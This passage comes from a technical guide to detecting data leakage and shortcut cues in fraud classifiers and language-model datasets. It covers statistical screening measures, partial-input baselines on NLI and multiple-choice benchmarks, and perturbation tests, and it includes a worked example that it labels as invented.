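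Sharma had given the classifier the discrepancy as a ready-made field, and that field's surprising strength was what exposed the problem. Deleting it was not enough, because the classifier could rebuild the relationship from the three fields behind it. Each question in a decision tree concerns one field, so a tree can't subtract, but it can approximate subtraction by narrowing ranges. One branch might collect transactions in which:

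- the sender's balance afterwards is below 1;
- the balance before is between 411,000 and 412,000;
- the amount is between 411,000 and 412,000.

Every transaction in that branch has a discrepancy of roughly 1,000 or less, and narrower ranges would make the match closer. The branch uses five questions. Sharma's classifier adds up the outputs of 300 trees, each up to six questions deep, so it can hold many such branches.

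Sharma therefore removed the sender's balances from before and after the payment and kept the amount. Removing only the later balance might have left much of the cue, because when a payment empties an account, the earlier balance equals the amount, and a tree can find that match from the two fields. After the correction, average precision fell to 0.768. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate information, since a bank knows a sender's balance before a payment.

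Sharma could have found a warning in the documentation before any training. According to Baselight's *ealaxi paysim1*, a copy of the dataset's description, PaySim cancels the transactions it detects as fraud, so the four balance fields "must not be used" for fraud detection. The advice is sound, but the reason given doesn't explain Sharma's result. A cancelled payment should leave the sender's balance unchanged, so the arithmetic would fail for frauds, but it nearly always works for them, so an auditor who reads such a warning still needs to look at the records.

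Sharma's corrected classifier keeps the recipient's two balances because their link to the label was much weaker. By the three questions, at least one of them should still be removed, however weakly it predicts fraud. The recipient's balance after a payment doesn't exist yet when the bank decides whether to approve the payment. The corrected score of 0.768 may therefore still overstate how well the classifier would perform in a system that has to act before the money moves.

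Derived fields need the same scrutiny. Sharma also tested a count of how many different senders had paid each recipient, and computed it from the complete dataset before splitting the data. One fraudulent transaction in the study went to an account with an opening balance of zero and nine known senders. Some of the nine may have paid only after that transaction, in which case a bank would not have known about them at the time. Sharma discloses this and warns against reading the results as performance on future payments.

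Batsyas and Yaduwanshi kept all four balance fields and do not mention the warning. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.91, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.90, and they call the approach highly effective. They report no model without the balances, so we can't tell how much of this performance depends on them. They removed four other fields after looking at how much each one varied and how well it predicted fraud. That kind of filter can't catch a leak, because a leaking field predicts fraud well. They also suggest running the model while payments await approval, and list balances among its inputs, but two of the four balances would not exist yet.

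In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) knowingly kept the same fields. They cite the warning, explain that little would be left to learn from without the balances, and ask readers to give more weight to their other three datasets. This disclosure doesn't make the scores more trustworthy, but it lets readers discount them.

### Reading rows and searching for label words

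A field can pass all three questions and still contain a cue, partly because people have habits that nobody writes down. *controlling leaks*, an article on Statistics.com, describes a model meant to recognise malignant moles in photographs. Doctors had placed a ruler only beside the moles they already suspected, so the model could use the ruler as a stand-in for the doctor's opinion. The photographs would pass a provenance check if a clinic took them before the diagnosis and will keep taking them the same way. The check would catch the problem only if the documentation mentioned the rulers, and whoever wrote it probably saw no reason to mention them.

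Free text creates a similar gap, because the questions are about a field as a whole rather than the values in it. A merchant's name passes, since the bank knows it at the time of payment and will know it in deployment. But in one particular dataset the names begin with "fraud_", and someone has to look at the names to discover that.

The simplest check is to read random rows from each class, in the exact form the model will receive. Sampling each class separately matters when one is rare. At Sparkov's fraud rate of 0.52%, 100 rows drawn from the whole dataset would probably contain no fraud. With 50 examples of each class side by side, a reader can notice a template, signature or ruler that appears mostly in one class.

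A single row is enough to reveal a prefix that every row shares, but a sample can miss rarer cues. If a phrase occurs in 5% of a class, a sample of 50 will miss it about 8% of the time, and if it occurs in 1%, about 60% of the time. A reader may also see a cue without recognising it, since a string like "HL2" means nothing to someone who doesn't know the company's telephone system.

Searching the whole dataset for label words finds some of what sampling misses. The search terms should include the label names, their synonyms and related forms, and words that people use once they know the answer. For fraud, these might be "fraud", "scam", "stolen", "suspicious", "chargeback", "dispute" and "blocked", and for the other class "legitimate", "genuine", "verified" and "normal". The search should ignore case and match terms inside longer strings, because many search tools treat an underscore as part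 of a word, and a whole-word search for "fraud" would then miss "fraud_Herzog Ltd". This looser search also produces false hits, such as "flag" in "Flagstaff", so someone has to read a few matches for each term.

The search should also cover any field names, file names and prompt wording that a language model will see. PaySim's isFlaggedFraud field marks only 16 transactions, so a decision tree would learn almost nothing from it. But a language model could reasonably interpret "isFlaggedFraud: 0" in the record of an actual fraud to mean that an earlier check had cleared the payment. Sharma excluded the field because it reflects a rule in the simulator, and Tan and colleagues left it out of their prompt.

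For each word, the auditor should note the share of rows in each class that contain it. A word found in 30% of frauds and 1% of legitimate transactions may be a statistical cue, which numerical screening would also catch. Screening would miss the Sparkov prefix because it would appear in all or nearly all rows of both classes, so the auditor has to treat the high count itself as the warning.

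## Measuring how well single fields and words predict the label

Numerical screening scores every field and every word by how well it predicts the label on its own. It can cover a vocabulary of thousands of words and pick out strings like "HL2" that mean nothing to a reader. A field or word with a high score is only a candidate shortcut, and the auditor still has to check it with the three questions about origin, timing and deployment.

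The auditor should compute the scores on the training data only, because using the test labels to choose which words to delete would be leakage.

### Scoring one word

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 card transactions, of which 50 are fraudulent, so the base rate is 5%. The word "prepaid" occurs in the descriptions of 40 transactions, and 20 of those are fraudulent. The word would get the same scores whether thieves like to buy prepaid cards or most of the recorded frauds came through one payment processor, which writes "prepaid" where others write "gift card".

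The most general screen is to train a classifier on one field at a time and compute its AUC or average precision. For a word, the classifier simply gives a higher score to transactions that contain it. Here 40% of frauds contain "prepaid", compared with 2.1% of legitimate transactions. Ties count as half, so:

AUC = 0.5 + (0.400 − 0.021) / 2 = 0.69

Flagging the examples that contain the word finds 40% of the frauds at a precision of 50%. Finding the rest requires flagging everything, which lowers precision to 5%. The average precision is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23, compared with 0.05 for random scores.

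For a field with many values, such as the merchant's name, the engineer should fit the one-field model on part of the training data and score it on another part. If a merchant occurs only once, the model learns a fraud rate of 0% or 100% from that transaction, and it will predict the label correctly if the engineer scores it on the same transaction.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

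PMI(word, fraud) = log₂ [P(word, fraud) / (P(word) × P(fraud))]

For "prepaid" this is log₂ [0.02 / (0.04 × 0.05)] = log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which means the fraud rate among transactions with the word is ten times the base rate.

Mutual information is the average PMI over every combination of word and label, weighted by how common each combination is:

| | Transactions | PMI | Share × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
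| Word, fraud | 20 | 3.322 | 0.0664 |
| Word, legitimate | 20 | −0.926 | −0.0185 |
| No word, fraud | 30 | −0.678 | −0.0203 |
| No word, legitimate | 930 | 0.028 | 0.0262 |

The last column adds up to 0.054 bits. To judge whether that is a lot, the auditor compares it with the label's entropy, the uncertainty about the label before seeing the record. The entropy here is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or 0.286 bits, so knowing whether the word is present removes about 19% of the uncertainty.

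Mutual information overrates fields with many values. A transaction number that is different in every row would score the full 0.286 bits, because each number occurs with only one label, even if it is useless for new transactions. Wang and colleagues therefore rank network-traffic fields by adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the score a field would get on average if someone shuffled the labels:

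AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max{H(X), H(Y)} − E[I])

I is the mutual information, E[I] is its average after shuffling, and H(X) and H(Y) are the entropies of the field and the label. Shuffling does not change the transaction number's mutual information, so its AMI is zero. The AMI of "prepaid" is about 0.19.

The last measure is the z-statistic, which Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use to find suspicious words:

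z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of transactions that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that are fraudulent, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word is irrelevant. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one third because their dataset had three equally common labels. For fraud, p₀ should be the base rate, which is 0.05 in this example. If "prepaid" had nothing to do with fraud, about two of the 40 transactions that contain it would be fraudulent, with a standard deviation of 1.4. In fact 20 are, so z = (0.50 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95 / 40), or about 13.

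The next table compares "prepaid" with a word that occurs once, in a fraud, and with a prefix that occurs in all 1,000 transactions.

| Measure | "Prepaid" | Word seen once, in a fraud | Prefix on every row |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0 |
| PMI with fraud (bits) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| z | 13.1 | 4.4 | 0 |

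The prefix scores the same as an irrelevant feature on every measure: zero on three, 0.5 for AUC, and the base rate for average precision. No threshold would separate it from harmless text. Wang and colleagues justify their screen by arguing that any feature a model exploits as a shortcut must share information with the label. That is a reasonable starting point for a model that learns its rules from the dataset, but GPT-4o had learned what "fraud" means elsewhere. Their procedure also discards constant fields before scoring, which is sensible for their purpose but would discard a field that held only the word "fraud". These screens can find statistical cues, but to find a purely semantic one, the auditor has to search for label words or test the model directly.

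Scoring each part of a dataset separately can also reveal differences that an overall score hides. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, screened a collection of multiple-choice questions in which the right answers came from real documents and a language model had written the wrong ones. Xin trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The better classifier's AUC on held-out options was 0.562 overall, about 0.58 for mathematics and science, and 0.416 for code. The odd result for code led Xin to read ten of the code questions. In all ten, the wrong option was the right answer with one small piece changed, a difference that the dataset's description had not mentioned.

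### Rare words and many tests

PMI ranks the word that occurs once above "prepaid", although one transaction is almost no evidence. A list sorted by PMI therefore tends to start with misspellings and one-off names. To correct this, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) added 100 to every count before computing PMI in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. With three labels, a word seen once then has counts of 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI is close to zero. That works in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of examples, but in a set of 1,000 transactions the added counts would outweigh the real counts for "prepaid" too.

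Gardner and colleagues recommend the z-statistic partly because it takes the number of occurrences into account. It does this well when the labels are balanced. For example, with three equally common labels, a word seen once gets a z of at most 1.4. But the formula is unreliable when one label is rare. At Sparkov's fraud rate of 0.52%, a word that occurs once, in a fraud, gets a z of 13.8, higher than that of "prepaid" in the example above. The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is reasonable only when the expected number of frauds among the word's transactions is large enough (a common rule of thumb is at least five). Here the expected number is 0.0052.

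Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided. For the word that occurs once in the 1,000 transactions, that probability is 5%, which is unremarkable. For "prepaid" it is about 1 in 10¹⁷. The bell curve gives roughly 1 in 10³⁹, so the z-statistic greatly exaggerates the evidence even for "prepaid", though the conclusion is the same.

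Testing many words also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 5,000 irrelevant words at the usual 5% level should expect about 250 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each word would need a p-value of 0.001% or less. Gardner and colleagues applied it to a vocabulary of 28,000 words at an overall level of 1%, which requires a z of about 5. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than the chosen level multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. It then keeps every word up to that point. With 5,000 words and a level of 5%, the cutoff for the hundredth word is 0.1%. The procedure aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the words kept are false alarms.

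*UNMASK* combines these safeguards. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false, so the screen can cover features such as sentence length as well as single words. The software tests each pattern against each label with Fisher's exact test and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It also requires a minimum number of occurrences and a minimum odds ratio, which is the odds of the label with the pattern divided by the odds without it. For "prepaid" that would be (20/20) / (30/930), or 31. Each pattern must then pass again on training examples held back from the first round, which removes many that passed by luck.

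An optional filter in *UNMASK* drops patterns that appear in nearly every example of a class, because they are probably part of what the label means. An auditor looking for leakage should turn this filter off, because an investigator's note such as "card reported stolen" might appear in nearly all the frauds and be dropped.

The minimum odds ratio matters most in large datasets, where even trivial differences become statistically significant. Suppose a word occurs in 100,000 of Sparkov's training transactions and 0.70% of those are fraudulent, against a base rate of 0.58%. Its z is about 5, which is still significant after Gardner and colleagues' correction, but a classifier would gain little from the word. Gardner and colleagues nevertheless warn against ignoring such words altogether. In their data, the two words with the highest z for one label were "for" and "to", which would have been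 far down a list ranked by PMI.

### Partial-input baselines

Screening word by word misses patterns that combine many weak signals. A partial-input baseline instead tests a whole part of the input. The engineer chooses a part that should not be enough for the task, removes everything else from the training and test examples, trains a new model on what remains, and scores it on the reduced test set. If the task requires what was removed, the model should do no better than always giving the most common label.

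The best-known experiments of this kind concern natural language inference. In this task a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict the label. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

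Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

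The workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption quickly, they added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats appeared in contradictions, probably because so many photos showed dogs. For entailment, the workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption didn't mention, which made the sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, because their sample answers described dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and said that puppies were running "to catch a stick".

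Working at the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that read both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues noted that some success without the premise may be harmless, since ordinary knowledge of the world is enough to tell that some sentences are unlikely to be true.

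Replacing crowd workers with language models can make the cues stronger. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones. The models' wording was also more repetitive. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. A classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three sets. All three models are now old, and a newer one might write more varied sentences, but datasets generated with newer models still need the same check.

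Multiple-choice tests of language models have a similar weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices without seeing the question:

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
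| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four choices to ten. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers, so a classifier may be able to recognise them by their style. GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of HellaSwag. The cleaning reduced the success of prompted models that saw only the choices, but a model trained on the choices did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

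A more recent case shows how fully a dataset's construction can reveal its labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines Who&When Pro, a benchmark in which a model is given the log of an AI agent's work and has to find the step that went wrong. The benchmark's makers had inserted the errors. Finding one should require comparing steps, as when an agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found the book. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-count classifier that was given one step at a time. It picked the faulty step in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 logs from another. GPT-4.1, given the complete logs, found 58.8% of the errors in the first set.

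Xu and Gao traced part of the problem to the first system's logs, where the steps after an inserted error contained no written reasoning. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore right in 310 of the 311 logs. The wording also revealed which steps were faulty. The classifier relied most on ordinary words such as "already", "so" and "now", which nobody would have thought to search for. Deleting the phrases that recurred across faulty steps lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%.

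### Interpreting a high or low score

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that full models, which read both sentences, rely heavily on these cues. They split SNLI's test set into "easy" examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and "hard" ones that it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is consistent with their conclusion, but the hypothesis-only classifier scored zero on the hard examples by definition, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right is probably using the premise as well.

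Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, without changing the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl rides her ox in a desert. Moving her from a lush green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label as before and be wrong.

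RoBERTa, a language model that Srikanth and Rudinger had trained on both sentences, labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI examples correctly, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. A strong partial-input score therefore doesn't prove that a full model ignores the rest of the input. But the title overstates the result. The model had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and when the rewriting turned a neutral example into an entailment, it was right only 42% of the time. Some of the drop may be because the rewritten examples were harder, but Srikanth and Rudinger accept that cues can mislead models.

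Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, raise the separate objection that a model may succeed on partial input by using the skills the test is meant to measure. They gave 12 language models only the answer choices from three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that usually have four choices. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. In a sample of ARC answers where models tried to guess the question, the guess matched its meaning in 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones.

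Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Their point still matters to anyone fixing a dataset, because a high score from the choices alone doesn't identify what needs fixing. In one question, a model chose "car engine" because the other three choices belonged in a kitchen. Replacing "car engine" with "gas stove" removed the shortcut. If a model instead answers by reconstructing the question from the choices, the question may need no repair. Reconstruction is less likely to explain Chandak and colleagues' results, because training on the choices raised their small model's score on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%. The gain probably came from patterns in how people and models had written the choices.

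A low score is even harder to interpret. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with an obvious cue that no partial-input baseline can find. They put one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the pair determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
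|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word occurs with all three labels. If the nine combinations are equally common, each word's mutual information with the label is zero, so a model that sees only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, while a model that sees both sentences can work out every label from the pair. Screens that test one field at a time have the same difficulty with PaySim's balances, because the cue is an arithmetic relationship between fields. Such combinations are also an exception to Wang and colleagues' argument, since a model can exploit a field that by itself has no association with the label.

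Feng and colleagues also found the problem in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, which would seldom help a person. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved a net 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. For instance, "camera" next to a hypothesis about a crying boy pointed to a contradiction, probably because people in photos smile at cameras. Poliak and colleagues' results on a dataset called SICK are another likely example. Their hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most common label, but Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the labels were highly predictable from the overlap between the two sentences, which can't be measured from the hypothesis alone.

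Researchers still sometimes read too much into a low score. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone. It concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts because these scores are below a chance level of 33.3%. But 33.3% is the accuracy of random guessing. If F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" scores only 16.7%, and "neutral" is the natural answer when there is no premise. The two models also appear to have been only prompted, not trained on the hypotheses. If so, they could not have learned the patterns in this dataset that the test is meant to detect.

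### Is every predictive word suspect?

Screening ordinary text for words that predict the label will flag hundreds of words, most of which look harmless. Gardner and colleagues argue that all of them are suspect in tasks meant to test language understanding. In their example, the word "amazing" usually occurs in positive film reviews, but it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. A model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write. Gardner and colleagues therefore define a "competency problem" as a task in which no single word makes any label more likely than another. They accept that "amazing" is useful to a company that only wants to sort reviews accurately.

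They also explain why large datasets rarely meet this standard. Suppose people who write examples for a two-label task start from an unbiased pool, but whenever a certain word occurs with the negative label, they discard the example with probability r and draw again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share with the positive label is then:

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more examples from the same people makes this deviation easier to detect but does not bring the share back to 50%. After about 2,000 occurrences, the word's z reaches 5.

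In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replies that this standard treats very different words alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both words in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but hardly anyone uses "amazing" as a criticism. A model that relies on "pizza" is therefore much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

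Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show how unusual a dataset would have to be to meet Gardner and colleagues' condition that no single word predicts the label. If reviews say equally often that the pizza "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing", neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment. But people rarely praise food by writing that it wasn't disappointing. Even in the balanced dataset, changing the adjective would reverse the correct label, so whether a word correlates with the label doesn't establish whether it is relevant or a shortcut. Eisenstein concludes that the cues to remove are words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change the correct answer, and that only someone who knows the task can identify them.

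This is the more useful rule for cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't work for every case. Workers overused "not" in contradictions, which makes it a cue, but deleting "not" from a sentence often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are common in language tasks and that neither standard fits them. A model should consider "not" but shouldn't decide the label from that word alone.

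The rule also needs adjusting for fraud. The label in a review dataset depends on the text, but a payment is fraudulent because of what happened, and editing its description would not change that. By the original test, every field would be suspect, including the amount. Eisenstein notes that when the label comes first and influences the text, one can instead ask whether the text would have been different if the label had been different. If thieves prefer prepaid cards, fraud affects how often "prepaid" appears, and the word is real evidence. If the word comes from one processor's template, fraud has no effect on it. An investigator's closing note would pass this test because the fraud led to it, so the auditor still has to check when someone wrote each field.

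## Testing whether a model uses the cue

Screening a dataset shows which cues a model could use. To find out whether a particular model uses one of them, an engineer runs a perturbation test, changing only that cue and measuring how the model's predictions change.

### How to run a perturbation test

The engineer samples records from each class and collects the model's predictions. They then change only the cue in copies of these records and collect predictions for the copies, using the same prompt and settings. The table shows four ways to edit the support emails to which the hotline software adds "Sent via HL2".

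| Edit | Example | What a changed prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the line from emails that have it | The model relied on the line |
| Replace | Change "HL2" to "KR7" | The model relied on this string, not just on the presence of a footer |
| Swap | Exchange the footers of an urgent and a routine email | The footer can outweigh the message |
| Insert | Add the line to emails that lack it | The line alone can change the answer |

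More than one of these tests is worth running, because their results can disagree. Suppose the hotline's emails also come from their own address, and the classifier labels an email urgent if it has either the line or that address. Deleting the line changes no predictions, because the address is still there, but inserting it into routine emails from other addresses makes the classifier label them all urgent.

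The edit must also leave the correct answer unchanged, which rules out deleting a word like "not".

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which *Belief-Sim* (2026) defines as the share of test examples whose predicted label changes when someone removes or alters the shortcut. That study used language models to simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation. Most of its flip rates were at or near zero, but one Qwen model changed 11% of its answers.

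A flip rate misses any change too small to cross the threshold between two labels. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, therefore measure the average shift in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of a label. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent within each class, a model that has learned the training data perfectly will shift every record by the same amount:

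shift = log [P(cue | urgent) / P(cue | routine)] − log [P(no cue | urgent) / P(no cue | routine)]

The hotline's line appears in 90% of urgent emails and 10% of routine ones, so the shift is log 9 − log (1/9), or 4.4, which multiplies the odds by 81. If the rest of the email gives no hint either way, the predicted probability of "urgent" is 90% with the line and 10% without it, so the label flips. If the wording alone gives a probability of 99%, the two figures are 99.9% and 92%, so the label stays the same even though the log-odds shift is just as large. For a café name that is equally common in positive and negative reviews, the formula gives zero, so a measured shift would suggest that the model learned the association elsewhere.

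Almost any edit can change a few answers, so the test needs controls. Matton and colleagues point out that an edited text may be longer or less fluent than the original, and that a truly neutral value may not exist. An engineer can submit some records twice, unedited, to measure how much the answers vary on their own. They can also replace the cue with a neutral word of the same length, and make a random edit of similar size elsewhere in the record. The model uses the cue only to the extent that changing it affects the answers more than these controls do.

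### A worked example

Suppose a bank tests a language model on 100 fraudulent and 100 legitimate transactions. The bank gives the model each transaction three times, with the merchant written as "fraud_Herzog Ltd", "store_Herzog Ltd" and "Herzog Ltd". The invented results below show how many transactions the model classifies as fraud.

| | "fraud_" | "store_" | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually fraud | 71 | 42 | 40 |
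| Actually legitimate | 38 | 9 | 8 |

With "fraud_", the model gets 71 frauds and 62 legitimate transactions right, or 133 of 200. With "store_", it gets 42 and 91 right, which is also 133. Accuracy is 66.5% both times, so someone who compared only the scores would conclude that the word made no difference. Counting the changed answers shows otherwise:

| Change | Class | New "fraud" answers | New "legitimate" answers | Flip rate (95% interval) |
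|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix to "store_" | Fraud | 5 | 3 | 8% (4% to 15%) |
| No prefix to "store_" | Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 5% (2% to 11%) |
| "store_" to "fraud_" | Fraud | 31 | 2 | 33% (25% to 43%) |
| "store_" to "fraud_" | Legitimate | 30 | 1 | 31% (23% to 41%) |

Adding a neutral prefix changes a few answers in both directions. Replacing that prefix with "fraud_" changes about a third of all answers, nearly all towards "fraud".

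Because the model classified the same transactions each time, the engineer can use a paired test. McNemar's test considers only the answers that changed and checks whether they changed equally often in each direction. Among the legitimate transactions, 30 answers changed to "fraud" and one changed to "legitimate". If the word had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 100 million.

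The share of legitimate transactions called fraud rose by (30 − 1) / 100, or 29 percentage points. The standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n, where b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction and n is the number of records. Here it is 4.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 20 to 38 points. Pairing is especially useful for the neutral prefix, where the standard error is 2.2 points but would have been 3.9 if the bank had used different transactions for each version.

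Shuster and colleagues deleted the word "fraud" from their merchant names and did not test replacing it with a neutral word. The change in their model's answers was too large for that control to have overturned the result, but the control would be essential with a weaker cue.

### Why language models need the test even without training

Screening can't rule out a semantic cue, so a pretrained language model needs a perturbation test even if it wasn't trained on the dataset.

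*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* used a perturbation test to measure the effect of such cues in 13 models. Each of 109 prompts contained an irrelevant concept and had a control without it. One prompt mentioned a field trip to the zoo and asked what was printed on a shirt, and its control left out "to the zoo". The researchers counted how often the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control was. If the concept had no effect, this would happen half the time. For GPT-4o it happened 70% to 85% of the time, depending on the similarity measure. Llama models trained to follow instructions usually showed a stronger effect than the versions without that training.

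The concept still influenced the answers when Chen and colleagues attached it to the wrong person, for example by writing that Henry likes koalas and then asking for Michael's favourite food. A suggestive word can therefore affect a model's answer even if it describes something else, such as the file a transaction came from.

Pretraining does not always create this risk. TabPFN and TabICL are models for tables that were pretrained on synthetic numbers. *ConTextTab* (Spinaci, Polewczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that both ignore column names and convert categories to codes without regard to their meaning, so renaming a column should not affect them. The paper's own model represents column names and text values by their meaning, so it needs the same test as a language model.

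### Column names in prediction

The most detailed recent perturbation tests of names concern the columns of a table. In their study of five language models and 20 scientific datasets, Ma and colleagues not only removed the names but also changed the match between names and values in several ways. The table shows the gain in R² over prompts without names, with five example rows:

| Names in the prompt | Gain in R² |
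|---|---|
| Correct | +0.343 |
| Correct, but with every column rescaled | +0.234 |
| Shuffled among the columns | +0.046 |
| Taken from an unrelated field of science | −0.063 |

Correct names helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. Shuffled names helped very little, even though they came from the right field, so the benefit depended mostly on each name describing the right values. Telling the models to pay attention to the names added only 0.014, which suggests they were already using the names.

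Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the examples contradict the names. In one task, the models predicted how far a beam bends, which depends much more on its depth than on its width. A score of +1 meant that the predictions followed the roles the names implied, and −1 meant that they followed the opposite roles. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score across 12 such tasks was −0.24, compared with −0.86 for the same examples without names, so the names still had a strong influence. With 20 contradicting examples, that influence fell towards zero.

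The models differed widely. Averaged over the tests with one to five contradicting examples, names accounted for 81% of Gemini 3 Flash's predictions and 4% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Adding labelled examples to a prompt may therefore reduce the influence of a misleading name, but a result for one model is weak evidence about another. These experiments tested numerical prediction, so the effects may differ in size for a classifier.

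In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had four language models classify rows from six fairly recent datasets without labelled examples. They then replaced the column names with numbers and the labels with "Class 0" and "Class 1", and removed the task description. Accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 percentage points on average across all 24. Two of the datasets were released after the newest model, and two others consisted of synthetic records from 2025, so memorised rows cannot explain the whole drop. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out some memorisation.

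However, the drop is weak evidence about shortcuts. A model with no examples can't know what "Class 0" means, so it can only guess. On a dataset of brain tumours with two classes, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The model may have found a real pattern and attached it to the wrong class. To isolate the effect of the column names, the researchers would have had to keep the label names and the task description.

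Field names can also affect a dataset before training, if an engineer asks a language model which fields to keep. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) compared selections made with real and anonymised names. Real names led to a much better selection on a Parkinson's disease dataset but made almost no difference on a student dropout dataset.

### The choice of reference

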